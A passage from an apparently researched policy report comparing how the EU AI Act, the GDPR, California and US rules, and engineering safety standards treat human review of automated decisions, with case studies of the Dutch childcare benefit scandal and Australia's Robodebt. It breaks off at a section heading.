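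The exemption for patterns in past decisions allows the software a larger role, and it is the only one of the four that depends on the quality of human review. A person must finish the assessment first, which guards against automation bias. The software may then compare it with earlier decisions and point out a discrepancy, for example in how a teacher has graded, but nobody may change the result without a "proper" review. The Commission interprets this as a meaningful and comprehensive review that considers both the elements of the original assessment and the software's output. The software should also explain the discrepancy.

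Providers might try to divide a high-risk system into harmless-looking parts. For example, one module might extract an applicant's work history, another compare it with the job description, and a third rank the applicants. The Commission would assess the modules as a single system if their joint outputs materially influence a decision about a person. It applies the same rule to agents that work through linked actions. A procedural part can keep its exemption only if it is genuinely separable and does not feed outputs into the assessment of individual cases.

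Profiling rules out all four exemptions. It means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their health, reliability, finances or performance at work. Sorting people by age or height does not necessarily count, because it may involve no prediction or judgement. In one of the Commission's examples, customs software that assesses the risk of a consignment from its route, container number and description is not profiling, because it evaluates goods. In another, a company uses a system to check its hiring decisions for departures from past patterns, and the system also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics in the process. The pattern check alone might have been exempt, but evaluating the recruiters makes the system high-risk.

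The bar on profiling matters a great deal for simple classifiers. Software that scores people for credit, jobs or benefits nearly always evaluates something about them, so it will usually stay in the high-risk tier even if its provider calls the score preparatory. But the bar applies only to software that meets the Act's definition of AI, which requires a system to infer how to generate its outputs. The Commission notes that not every automated decision-making system meets this definition. A harmful program that only applies fixed arithmetic might therefore fall outside the Act entirely.

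Providers decide for themselves whether an exemption applies. They must document their reasoning, which national authorities can ask to see, and register the system in an EU database. The July amendments shortened the registration form but kept the duty to register. The law firm Osborne Clarke warned clients in *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) that the exemptions could be narrower than many providers expect.

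The draft guidelines are not binding and may still change. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission took comments until 23 July 2026 and planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year, according to Secure Privacy, a compliance company.

### Whether a reviewer should lower the tier

In the draft, the Commission states that the intended purpose is "the only relevant determinant" of whether an Annex III use makes a system high-risk, and a human reviewer does not change that purpose. How people are involved can help to show that a task is procedural or preparatory. But a provider cannot move a system to a lower tier simply by requiring someone to review its outputs, because the Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems.

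This is classification by inherent risk. The best reason for it is that putting a system in a lower tier because people review its output could remove the legal duties that help make the review effective. Suppose a benefits office's scoring software escapes the high-risk tier because caseworkers review every score. The Act then no longer requires the office to give this work to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, or the provider to design the software so that reviewers can stay alert to automation bias. The office could cut the review to a minute per file, and the software would stay in the lower tier until somebody noticed, even though the reason for putting it there was gone.

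There are practical reasons too. A provider classifies its system before sale, when nobody can yet measure how often a customer's staff will catch its errors. Promising human review is also very easy, since almost any scoring tool can come with an instruction that a person makes the final decision. Police officers in Durham formally made the final decision, but they frequently followed the reoffending score.

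The case for classifying by residual risk is that classifying by inherent risk treats very different situations alike. Two offices might each use the same software on 100,000 claims a year, with 4% of its outputs wrong. Reviewers in the first office catch 90% of the 4,000 errors, so 400 get through. Reviewers in the second catch 5%, so 3,800 get through. The Act puts the software in the same tier in both offices. The first office has paid for a much better check but gets no relief from the Act's other duties, so its managers have little legal incentive to do more than the minimum.

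Under the Commission's rule, human involvement has no effect on the tier, so a lack of it does not move a system into a higher one. A system whose use is missing from Annex III stays out of the high-risk tier even if it acts on millions of people and nobody ever looks at its outputs. The quality of classification by inherent risk therefore depends on the quality of the list of uses.

Under EU law, a system's risk tier can also depend on its safeguards, and therefore on the risk that remains once they are in place. Since 2 December 2026, the EU has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. A provider may not sell a system intended for this purpose. If such material is only a foreseeable and reproducible result of a system made for other purposes, the ban applies only when the system lacks "reasonable and adequate"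 safeguards. The European Parliament and Council explain that safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. They mention refusal training, filters and abuse detection as possible measures.

This does not show that human review should count in the same way. A company can test an image filter before release by trying to get round it, then ship the tested filter with the product, although people can sometimes remove it from a model they can download. The quality of a caseworker's review depends on each office's staffing, training and targets, and it can change without any change to the software. The filter is therefore much easier to verify than the review, so the law has good reason to treat them differently.

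The Commission's rule therefore seems right for a system that nobody has used yet, but the argument for it is weaker once there is evidence from use. If an independent examiner has planted errors in an office's caseload and found that staff catch 90% of them, a regulator could reasonably relax some duties, such as the frequency of audits, but should still require continued measurement. If the careful office's catch rate later fell to 30%, the errors getting through would rise from 400 to 2,800 a year, and the office and the regulator might both be unaware of it without further tests.

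### Solely automated decisions under the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, takes the opposite approach to human involvement. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right does not apply to decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

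Article 22 of the GDPR protects people from particular decisions rather than sorting systems into tiers, so the same software can be within its scope in one office and outside it in the next. It covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. In guidelines finalised in 2018, Europe's data protection authorities rejected a literal reading of that word, which would let a bank avoid the article by paying a clerk to press "confirm". Under the guidelines, human involvement counts only if someone with the authority and competence to change the decision oversees it meaningfully and considers all the relevant data.

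The Court of Justice went further in its SCHUFA judgment of 7 December 2023 (case C-634/21). SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates scores for how likely people are to repay a debt and sells them to lenders. A woman who had been refused a loan asked the agency about her data and how it had reached her score. SCHUFA explained in general terms how its scoring worked but refused to reveal which factors it used and how it weighted them, claiming that this was a trade secret. It also argued that the lenders made the decisions and that it only supplied them with information.

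The court disagreed and held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if a lender "draws strongly" on it to enter into, carry out or end a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, banks refused consumer loans to applicants with low scores in almost all cases. The Court of Justice was also concerned about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant could not demand an explanation from the agency, and the bank would usually be unable to explain a score it had not calculated.

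SCHUFA is probably the closest EU case law comes to the functional criterion. The court focused on the output that determines the result rather than on the person who formally decides, and it placed responsibility on the company that produces that output. A passive score can therefore count as a decision. The EDPS's later "presumption of automation by default" follows much the same reasoning.

The court, however, gave no figure for how often a lender must follow a score to count as drawing strongly on it. Heavy reliance, like a low override rate, also does not by itself show how many wrong scores go uncorrected, since a bank that nearly always follows an accurate score may do little harm.

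In November 2025, the Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 of the GDPR. The new text would replace the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with a list of conditions under which organisations may make them. It would also clarify that automation can be necessary for a contract even if a person could have made the same decision. The word "solely" would remain, which would leave open what counts as human involvement. The Commission put this change in a separate bill from its AI amendments, and the regulation of July 2026 left Article 22 unchanged.

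### California's reviewer and the federal "principal basis"

California has written a definition of a real reviewer into its rules. The state's privacy agency regulates technology that uses personal information to replace, or substantially replace, human decision-making in significant decisions about matters such as jobs, housing, education, lending and healthcare. Technology substantially replaces a human if a business uses its output to make a decision without human involvement. For involvement to count, the reviewer must:

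- know how to interpret and use the output
- review and analyse the output together with any other relevant information
- have the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

These conditions cover much of what Sterz and colleagues mean by epistemic access and causal power. They would exclude a clerk who sees only a fraud score. They do not mention the time available for each case or pressure from managers, although a reviewer with thirty seconds per file could hardly analyse it.

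Unless a business has a qualifying reviewer, the rules on automated decisions require it to tell people about the technology before using it, explain its use on request and, with some exceptions, let them opt out. The rules took effect on 1 January 2026 and gave businesses already using such technology until 1 January 2027 to comply. An earlier draft also covered technology whose output was a key factor in a human's decision. The agency dropped that wording in 2025, which left many scoring tools outside the rules as long as a person does the required analysis.

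The US federal government uses a broader test for its own AI. In memo M-25-21 of April 2025, the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal agencies, defined AI as "high-impact" when its output serves as a principal basis for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on interests such as civil rights, access to credit or employment, health and safety, and critical infrastructure. A use can be high-impact whether or not a person oversees the decision. Agencies had a year to adopt minimum practices, including testing before deployment, impact assessments, ongoing monitoring, human oversight and a way to appeal. They had to stop using systems that did not comply unless they had a waiver.

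The memo's "principal basis" test resembles the SCHUFA test, because both can cover a system even when a person signs the decision. Neither "principal basis" nor SCHUFA's "draws strongly" has a numerical threshold. The memo leaves most of the judgement to the agency that wants to use the system, and it binds only the federal government.

The differences are easiest to see in one example. Suppose three employers use the same software to score job applicants. At the first, the software rejects people automatically. At the second, a manager sees only the score and approves every rejection. At the third, trained managers read each application, weigh the score against it and have full authority to disagree. Supposing that each set of rules applied to all three, and that no exception did, the likely results would be:

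| Rules | Automatic rejection | Approval of every score | Full review |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act | High-risk | High-risk | High-risk |
| GDPR Article 22 | Applies | Applies | Probably does not apply |
| California | Applies | Applies | Does not apply |
| Federal memo | High-impact | High-impact | Depends on the weight of the score |

All four sets of rules cover the manager who approves every score, a case that a tier based only on a person's presence would miss. They differ only on the third employer. The functional criterion would also require knowing how many of the wrong scores that employer's managers correct. Diligent managers who cannot recognise a bad score could miss most of the errors, and the employer would still be outside California's rules.

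## Safety standards that tier software by what can stop its errors

California's test for a real reviewer is new to privacy law, but safety engineers have applied a similar test to software for decades. Before deciding how thoroughly to examine a program in a weapon, car or medical device, they work out what harm a wrong output could cause and whether anything outside the program would prevent that harm. Their standards are the closest working precedent for the functional criterion.

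Engineers tiered software by what can stop its errors partly because they couldn't count its failures the way a factory can test a thousand valves and record how many stick. The US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), the military standard known as MIL-STD-882E, calls the probability that a single software function will fail "difficult at best" to determine, because most software is written for one application and has no useful history. The standard therefore combines severity with the degree of control the software has over hardware.

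### Five categories of control

MIL-STD-882E has five software control categories. The "control entity" in its definitions may be a person or another device.

| Category | What the software does | What could stop an error |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Controls hardware that could cause harm | Nothing can detect the error and intervene safely before the harm |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Controls such hardware, or displays information on which an operator must act at once | Independent safety mechanisms with time to work or, for a display, the operator's immediate response |
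| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that a control entity must complete, or produces information for critical decisions | Several independent safeguards for each hazardous condition |
| 4. Influential | Gives an operator safety-related information for decisions | The operator doesn't need to act to avoid an accident |
| 5. No safety impact | Has no control over such hardware and provides no safety-significant information | No safeguard needed |

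Category 1 covers software with no planned way to catch an error in time, so despite its name it does not include all software that runs by itself. A program that runs a pump for months without human help falls outside category 1 if a mechanical relief valve would open before the pressure became dangerous. Even a crude timer that fires a charge belongs in category 1 if nothing could interrupt the firing. The definition includes complex functions with many interacting parts, but no category depends on how intelligent the software is.

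Software that only displays information can fall into category 2, 3 or 4, depending on what else protects people. If the operator must respond to a warning immediately and a faulty display would let the accident happen, the display is in category 2, alongside software that moves machinery. A scale based on autonomy would put all three kinds of display at the bottom.

The next step is to rate severity. An accident is catastrophic if it could kill someone, cause permanent total disability or irreversible significant environmental damage, or cost at least $10 million. It is critical if, for example, it could put three people in hospital or cost at least $1 million. Marginal and negligible accidents are smaller still. The category and the severity together give a criticality index:

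| Control category | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The index determines how much work the developers must do. At index 1, they analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and do in-depth safety testing. At index 2 they can skip the code analysis, and at index 3 they can also skip the design analysis. Index 4 requires only safety-specific testing, and index 5 requires nothing further once safety engineers have confirmed the rating.

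For a boiler that could explode and kill someone, software that controls the burner with nothing able to intervene is in category 1 and gets index 1. A screen that tells an operator to open a vent immediately, with no other protection, is in category 2 and also gets index 1. Such a screen can therefore need as much scrutiny as the burner software, even though it moves no machinery. If engineers add independent gauges and an automatic relief valve, the same screen could move to category 3 and index 2. A screen that only shows long-term wear, to help staff plan maintenance, would be in category 4 and get index 3.

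These categories are still in force. The latest version of the standard is the Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), which amends the 2012 text. Arnold Engineering Development Complex's *The Department of the Air Force Mishap Prevention Program* (2026), which sets rules for an Air Force test centre, cites the amended standard and repeats its categories and matrix, but labels the categories with letters instead of numbers.

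### How much credit a human check gets

MIL-STD-882E ranks safeguards by effectiveness. The best is a design that removes the hazard, followed by a design change that reduces it, engineered devices that interrupt an accident, and warning devices. Signs, procedures, training and protective equipment come last, and the Department of Defense advises against relying on them alone for catastrophic or critical hazards. An instruction to "check the output carefully" would fall in the last group.

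The test centre, Arnold Engineering Development Complex, goes further by citing error rates of between one in ten and one in a thousand for people in safety-critical work. If its analysts count a person as a major safeguard, they cannot rate an accident as less likely than "occasional", which the centre defines as one failure in 100 to 999 cycles. Under the military standard's risk matrix, a catastrophic accident at that likelihood is still a high risk. The centre's commander must personally accept any high risk, and staff must review it every year.

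The test centre rates each hazard before and after safeguards, and it caps how much human review can lower the rating. This is a useful compromise between the EU AI Act, which gives no credit for human review, and the GDPR, which can exempt a reviewed decision entirely. The centre's rules also require staff to formally validate major safeguards. The cap is blunt, since it is the same for superb and average inspectors, but it prevents a manager from turning a grave risk into a minor one by adding a sign-off.

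### Controllability in cars

ISO 26262, the car industry's main standard for faults in electronic systems, uses the driver's chance of avoiding harm as one of three inputs that determine the tier. The published edition is ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018). A ballot on the draft of one part of the third edition opened on 14 October 2026, and the testing company UL expected publication in 2027 in its *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024).

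*Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic Automated Lane Centering System* (Brewer, Becker et al., 2018), a study for the American road safety regulator, describes how analysts rate a hazard. They first list the situations in which a fault could occur, such as driving fast on a wet road. For each one they rate severity from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries), exposure from E0 (incredibly unlikely) to E4 (high probability), and controllability from C0 (controllable in general) to C3 (difficult to control or uncontrollable). They use a grid to combine the three ratings into one, then give the hazard the worst combined rating it gets in any situation.

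The tiers are called Automotive Safety Integrity Levels and run from A to D, with D the strictest. "QM" means that ordinary quality management is enough. For the worst severity, S3, the grid is:

| Exposure | C1: simply controllable | C2: normally controllable | C3: difficult or uncontrollable |
|---|---|---|---|
| E1: very low | QM | QM | A |
| E2: low | QM | A | B |
| E3: medium | A | B | C |
| E4: high | B | C | D |

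Jama Software's *What Is an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL)?* gives the same grid and adds that a hazard rated C0 drops out of the process no matter how severe it is.

Suppose a lane-centring system could wrongly steer a car towards oncoming traffic on ordinary roads, where a crash might kill. Severity and exposure are both at their maximum. If the steering motor is too strong for most people to resist, controllability is C3 and the hazard is level D. Limiting the motor's force so that almost any driver can hold the wheel straight changes controllability to C1 and the hazard to level B, though the software may be identical.

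An annex to the standard gives rough percentages for these classes, whereas general guidance on human oversight gives none. At C1, at least 99% of drivers or other road users can usually avoid the harm, at C2 at least 90% can, and at C3 fewer than 90% can. Level D can therefore apply even when most drivers could avoid the harm.

The percentages are only as reliable as the evidence for them. Analysts often have to judge controllability before anyone has driven the car, and two teams can disagree. The engineering society SAE publishes worked ratings to make these judgments more consistent, but its *Considerations for ISO 26262 ASIL Hazard Classification* (2023) covers only collision hazards from systems that control a vehicle's motion.

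Automation can also make the driver less able to catch its errors. Brewer and colleagues looked at cars that steer and control their own speed while the driver is supposed to keep watching. In simulator studies they cite, less than an hour of automated driving delayed people's braking by 0.8 to 1.5 seconds, in which a car at 108 km/h travels another 24 to 45 metres. Other research suggested that a driver may need about ten seconds to refocus on the road, or 300 metres at the same speed. They therefore rated such cars twice, once with an engaged driver and once with an inattentive one, treating inattention as a foreseeable misuse. For the most automated cars, some of which have no steering wheel or pedals, they assumed C3 throughout.

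In practice, the tier will often rise with autonomy, but it rises because the driver can no longer catch the error. Brewer and colleagues show that losing the driver's correction can also affect a component that has not become more autonomous. Engineers usually rate power steering on the assumption that an alert driver will correct a fault. Once an automated system uses that steering to guide the car, the assumption may fail, and the steering may need backup parts it did not need before.

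### Medical software and the clinician

Under the international standard for medical device software, IEC 62304 (as amended in 2015), manufacturers classify a program on the assumption that it will fail, setting the probability of failure at one. The US military's software safety handbook likewise sets the chance of a software error at one where no analysis supports a lower figure, according to a presentation published by NDIA, a defence industry association.

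The manufacturer then puts the software in class A if the failure cannot contribute to a hazardous situation, or if safeguards outside the software make the risk acceptable. If the risk remains unacceptable, the software is in class B when the possible injury is not serious, and in class C when it could be serious or fatal. A higher class requires more design work, testing and documentation.

A software fault in a pump that delivers a painkiller could cause a fatal overdose. If a separate mechanical limiter reliably keeps the flow at a harmless rate, the software could be in class A. If the only protection is a dose-checking routine inside the same program, the software is in class C, because the rule doesn't count a check that might fail along with the software. The rule is less strict about relying on people than the Air Force test centre's cap, since a healthcare procedure can also count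 as an outside safeguard.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) applies two related tests. In January 2025, it published draft guidance on AI that drug companies use to produce evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. The draft bases "model risk" on two factors. Model influence is how much the AI's output contributes to a decision compared with other evidence, and decision consequence is how bad the results of a wrong decision could be. In one of the FDA's examples, a model alone decides which trial participants can go home after taking a drug that may cause a life-threatening reaction. Both factors are high, so the model risk is high. In another, a model checks how full vials are at a factory that also measures a sample of them independently. A wrong volume could still have serious consequences, but the independent measurements reduce the model's influence, so its risk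 is lower.

Model influence is similar to the SCHUFA test and has the same weakness. A model's influence is rated lower when there is other evidence, but that evidence reduces harm only if it would expose the model's mistakes.

The FDA's other test determines whether software that advises clinicians is a medical device at all. Congress exempted some of this software in 2016. To qualify, the software must be intended to let a health professional independently review the basis of its recommendations, so that the professional does not rely primarily on them, among other conditions. The developer should explain in plain language what information the software uses, how it reaches a recommendation and where its limits lie. The agency does not think software can meet this test when a decision is urgent, as with a sepsis alarm, because the clinician has no time for the review.

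In January 2026, the FDA somewhat relaxed its guidance on this exemption. It no longer intends to enforce device requirements against software that offers a single recommendation where only one option is clinically appropriate, provided that the software meets the other conditions. Independent review is still one of those conditions, but the software only has to make the review possible. It stays exempt even if a doctor accepts every recommendation without reading the explanation, so the exemption can cover a tool whose errors nobody catches.

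### What carries over to AI

Navy engineers Nagy and Sivapragasam (2021) applied the military method to AI in *Functional Hazard Analysis and Subsystem Hazard Analysis of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Functions*. In their invented example, two robots carry hazardous packages to one recipient, whom they recognise with a neural network. Delivery to the wrong person counts as a catastrophe. The standard's severity ratings, control categories and criticality indices worked as well for this recognition function as for ordinary software, since at that stage of the analysis "it does not matter" whether the function contains AI.

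Index 1 requires an analysis of the code, but reading the code of a trained network reveals little about what it will do. Testing every possible input would take far too long, even for small systems. Nagy and Sivapragasam therefore recommend asking whether conventional code could do the job and, if it can't, adding a person or conventional equipment as an independent check. This check could move a function with catastrophic consequences from category 1 or 2 to category 3, which would change its index from 1 to 2.

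Tiering software by what can stop its errors makes good sense when nobody can fully inspect the software, because it puts the effort into barriers that engineers can test. Inspection remains a problem, though, because Index 2 still requires an analysis of the design, and the Navy team lists as an open question what such an analysis means when even the developers have a limited understanding of the network. A category 3 rating also requires independent safeguards, which rules out a second model with the same blind spots as the first.

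A harder objection is that these standards require analysts to know the hazards in advance, and a general-purpose model has uses that its developer has never thought of. Their coverage also reflects the industries that wrote them. MIL-STD-882E rates deaths, injuries, environmental damage and financial loss, so it has no obvious category for unfairly losing a job. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions and excludes a system's "nominal performance", so it does not apply when a camera system works exactly as designed but fails to recognise a pedestrian in an unusual costume. A separate standard, ISO 21448, covers that kind of failure.

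Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) relies less on a list of faulty parts. It treats an accident as a failure of control, which can happen even when no component breaks. Analysts define the losses they want to prevent, draw the loops that connect controllers, sensors and machinery, and list every action a controller can take. They then ask when taking or omitting each action would be unsafe, and what could cause that. In a benefits office, one unsafe action would be stopping payments to an eligible family, and the causes might include a wrong score, a missing document or a clerk with no time to check. DSIAC's *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI based Mission Software Applications* (2024), a defence webinar, fits this method into the military standard's eight-step process.

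STPA still starts with losses that someone has identified. According to the theory of "normal accidents" that Williams and Yampolskiy draw on, some accidents in complex systems arise from interactions that operators cannot understand as they happen. An extra safeguard can also make matters worse. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, two pressure gauges gave conflicting readings, which added to the operators' confusion. Under a classification based on the number of independent safeguards, both gauges would count in the plant's favor.

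The standards also assume an identifiable operator. A driver can see the road, can steer and shares the danger, which meets most of the conditions for an effective check without any help from a manager. A clerk who approves fraud scores may have none of these advantages, and nobody may be watching when a recommender orders a million people's feeds. For driverless cars, engineers assumed the worst controllability class. The same approach suits other AI systems, so a system with no demonstrated check should be placed in the tier for systems that have none.

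Finally, the standards rate a fixed function, such as braking, while a language model can have many functions. Engineers would handle this by rating each use separately and repeating the rating after a change. Arnold Engineering Development Complex requires a new assessment whenever staff modify a system, and the FDA's draft on drug evidence limits each assessment of a model to a defined "context of use". Rating each use is practical for an organisation that deploys a model, but much less so for the model's developer.

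*MIL-STD-882E* (DeLuca and Vega, 2024) reports that a Pentagon working group found 62 gaps in the standard, not all of them about AI. Any new edition would need further approval. The Department of Defense separately calls it "imperative" to develop system safety engineering further as autonomous and AI systems arrive.

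## Welfare fraud scoring in the Netherlands and automated debts in Australia

Safety engineers ask what could stop a wrong output, and the same question applies to a benefits office. In the Netherlands, a risk model ranked applications for childcare benefit, and officials reviewed those ranked highest. In Australia, the Robodebt scheme estimated people's income by averaging and raised debts without an official first confirming the figures. Both systems were simple and had no goals of their own, yet both governments demanded money from very large numbers of people who did not owe it.

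### How the Dutch model chose applications

The Dutch government has paid childcare benefit since 2005. The benefit covers up to 96% of childcare costs for parents on low incomes, according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021). The tax authority pays in advance, using the parents' own estimate of their income, and settles the final amount later. Van Nispen (2024), who chaired an inquiry into the government's anti-fraud policy, told parliament that this arrangement put large financial risks on families.

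Checking benefit applications before paying them became a political priority in 2013, when the media exposed a Bulgarian gang that had used fake addresses to collect Dutch housing and healthcare benefits. From April 2013 until November 2019, the tax authority used a risk classification model to choose which childcare and rent benefit applications its staff would check by hand. Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021), a letter from the finance ministry to parliament, is one of the fullest official descriptions of the model.

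The model ran once a month, just before payment. It checked new applications and changes to existing ones against several dozen indicators. For childcare benefit, these included the family's income, existing benefit debts, the number of children, whether the parent had a partner, the type of childcare and its distance from home. Staff had built the model from examples of correct and incorrect applications, and it gave more weight to indicators that separated the two groups well. If mistakes were more common when the childcare was more than, say, ten kilometres from home, a longer distance would raise the score.

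Scores ran from 0 to 1. The average was 0.05, and more than 90% of applications scored below 0.2. The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, found in 2020 that the 100 applications with the highest scores went to staff for manual review. The tax authority said that in principle it reviewed every application scoring above 0.8, then those with the next highest scores. The number of applications reviewed also depended on how many staff were available.

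One indicator recorded whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship, and a "no" raised the score. The tax authority included it partly because of the Bulgarian fraud and partly because staff had found more mistakes in applications from foreign nationals. The indicator could not produce a high score on its own. Its predictive value faded as the model received more examples of correct applications from people without Dutch nationality, and the tax authority removed it from the childcare model in October 2018. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens nevertheless judged the use of the indicator unlawful and discriminatory, and concluded that less intrusive methods had been available.

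### What the reviewers knew

Reviewers did not know an application's score and never learned why the model had selected it. Hiding the score can reduce automation bias, but selection alone could make a file look suspicious, and reviewers had no reason to check it against. Suppose the model selected a mother mainly because she lived far from her childcare. An official who knew this could find out that the nursery was next to her workplace and close the case. Without that information, officials had to search the whole file for anything wrong.

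In other respects the check looked sound. Reviewers compared the application with the legal requirements, could ask the parent for documents and could approve the payment. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, they had causal power and at least some epistemic access. The check was weakest when evidence was missing. The Ministerie van Financiën acknowledged that the office could wrongly reduce the benefit if a parent did not send a document or the office failed to record it properly. Amnesty International found that parents who asked which evidence was missing often got no answer.

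The benefits department, which employed the reviewers, also had a financial reason to find mistakes. In 2013, it received €25 million for extra checks, on condition that it recoup the sum every year by reducing incorrect awards. Managers ran the department on this basis until 2019, according to the Childcare Allowance Parliamentary Inquiry Committee's *Unprecedented injustice* (2020). Amnesty International calls this a perverse incentive to seize as much money as possible, whether or not the accusations were correct.

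Accounts differ on what happened immediately after selection. Amnesty International says the tax authority suspended payments. The finance ministry says the authority delayed the first payment on new applications, sometimes by several months, and withheld requested increases on existing ones while it continued to pay the old amount. The ministry's account is more detailed and fits what the tax authority told Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, so it is probably closer to the normal procedure. Under that procedure, parents still had childcare bills to pay while they waited for a first payment.

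### From a small mistake to a full repayment

The largest demands came from an approach the inquiry committee calls "all or nothing". If officials found that a signature was missing or that parents had not paid their full share of the childcare costs, they reclaimed the whole year's benefit, even though the parents had already spent it on childcare.

A hypothetical family has childcare costs of €12,500 and receives a benefit covering 96% of them, or €12,000. Its own share is €500, but it pays only €400. A proportionate rule would set the benefit at 96% of the €12,400 actually paid for childcare, or €11,904, and reclaim €96. Under the all-or-nothing approach, the family owes the full €12,000, 125 times as much. A high-earning family that got back a third of the same costs would have to repay about €4,200 for the same kind of mistake, so the poorest families faced the largest debts.

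Many families could not spread the debt over a manageable period because the tax authority refused personal repayment plans to parents it considered guilty of malice or gross negligence. These parents had to repay in 24 equal monthly instalments (€500 each in the example), and those who failed to pay risked the seizure of their cars or the forced sale of their homes. According to Amnesty International, parents whom officials had labelled as fraudsters were automatically considered guilty of malice or gross negligence if they had to repay more than €3,000.

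The law did not explicitly require any of this. In 2004, the Council of State, which advises on bills and is also the highest court for such cases, recommended a hardship clause to allow exceptions. The cabinet declined, arguing in effect that an office making so many payments had to operate like a machine. In 2009, the State Advocate, the government's lawyer, advised that officials could reclaim a proportionate amount and called the stricter reading no more than "arguable". The tax authority chose the stricter reading, and the Council of State accepted it in court until October 2019, so people who appealed against a disproportionate demand before then were likely to lose.

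### What the model caused and what officials caused

Much of the harm came from outside the model. A separate anti-fraud team investigated childcare agencies, and the tax authority then stopped benefits for whole groups of parents who used them. In one such case, CAF 11, investigators had found no evidence of fraud at the agency. The tax authority told the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) that the model did not select these cases, although staff sometimes looked up parents' risk scores to add to a fraud report.

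A rough calculation also suggests that the model selected only a minority of the families. A hundred reviews a month from April 2013 to November 2019 would come to 8,000, while 42,000 parents had come forward as victims by June 2021, according to Amnesty International. The number of reviews varied with staffing, and some of the parents may not have had a valid claim, but the gap is large enough that the conclusion probably still holds.

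For cases that went through the model, it determined which families were checked, while the officials' all-or-nothing approach determined how much they had to repay after a mistake. If the tax authority had picked the same number of applications at random and kept the all-or-nothing approach, other families would have received ruinous demands, though probably fewer of them. If it had kept the model but reclaimed only proportionate amounts, the selected families would still have faced delays and intrusive questions, but their bills would have been much smaller.

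The way people were selected for checks was part of the injustice. The Dutch Ministry of Finance reported that people without Dutch nationality, single parents and families with incomes below €20,000 were over-represented among the 1,000 highest scores. It attributed part of this to the design of the benefit, which pays most to people on low incomes, but could not rule out bias. According to NL Times' *Ethnically diverse parents targeted far more often* (2022), the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights analysed all childcare benefit applications from 2014 and 2018 and found that parents of foreign descent were on average up to twice as likely to face some kind of check.

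Staff also added reviewed applications to the model's training examples, along with some they picked at random, so the model learned to predict what officials would count as a mistake, however trivial. A small personal contribution often raised the score a lot, and the poorest families pay the smallest contributions.

A measure of harm that counts only wrong outputs can miss this kind of harm. A high score could correctly flag an application that contained a mistake and still lead to a demand 125 times too large, because there was no check on the size of the demand.

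The cabinet resigned over the scandal in January 2021. The government promised at least €30,000 to every parent it had wrongly accused of fraud, and by June 2021 it had paid 19,000 of the 42,000 who had come forward. The Dutch data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million that December for its handling of nationality data, Computable reported. A news report in the AI Incident Database mentions a further penalty in April 2022.

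Van Nispen's inquiry reported in February 2024. According to the House of Representatives' summary, *Parliamentary committee of inquiry into Fraud Policy and Public Service Provision*, the inquiry found that the cabinet and parliament had fallen short, the agencies had acted unlawfully and the courts had failed to protect people. It also found that using data against fraud had violated rights to privacy and equal treatment, and warned that the underlying patterns persisted.

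### How Robodebt calculated a debt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015, used no learned model. It compared the earnings that people on benefits had reported to the welfare agency with the figures employers had given the tax office. People reported their earnings for each fortnight, but an employer's figure could cover a whole year. According to the official account quoted in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings*, on the legal blog barnoldlaw (2023), the scheme divided the employer's total evenly across the fortnights and compared the result with the income allowed. Schneider's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* explains that the law required the agency to use what a person had actually earned in each fortnight.

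Suppose a woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for the first 13 fortnights of the tax year, then loses her job and receives a benefit of $600 a fortnight for the other 13. She truthfully reports that she earns nothing while on the benefit. In this simplified system, a claimant can earn $150 a fortnight without penalty and loses 50 cents of benefit for every dollar above that. Her annual earnings are $26,000, an average of $1,000 a fortnight.

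| | Actual earnings | Averaged earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Income in each fortnight on benefit | $0 | $1,000 |
| Reduction in benefit | $0 | $425 |
| Benefit due each fortnight | $600 | $175 |
| Overpayment over 13 fortnights | $0 | $5,525 |

She owes nothing, but averaging produces a debt of $5,525, or $6,077.50 with the 10% penalty the scheme could add. The employer's figure is accurate. The error comes from spreading wages she earned before her claim across fortnights when she earned nothing. If she had earned $1,000 every fortnight and hidden it, the same calculation would have been correct.

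Averaging is therefore reliable only for people with steady earnings, which many people on benefits don't have. An expert who wrote a report on the scheme pointed out on Austaxpolicy that averaging suits students especially badly, because the academic and tax years do not coincide. The public inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), called income averaging without other evidence "patently unreliable" in its preface, which appears in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023).

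### The step that Robodebt removed

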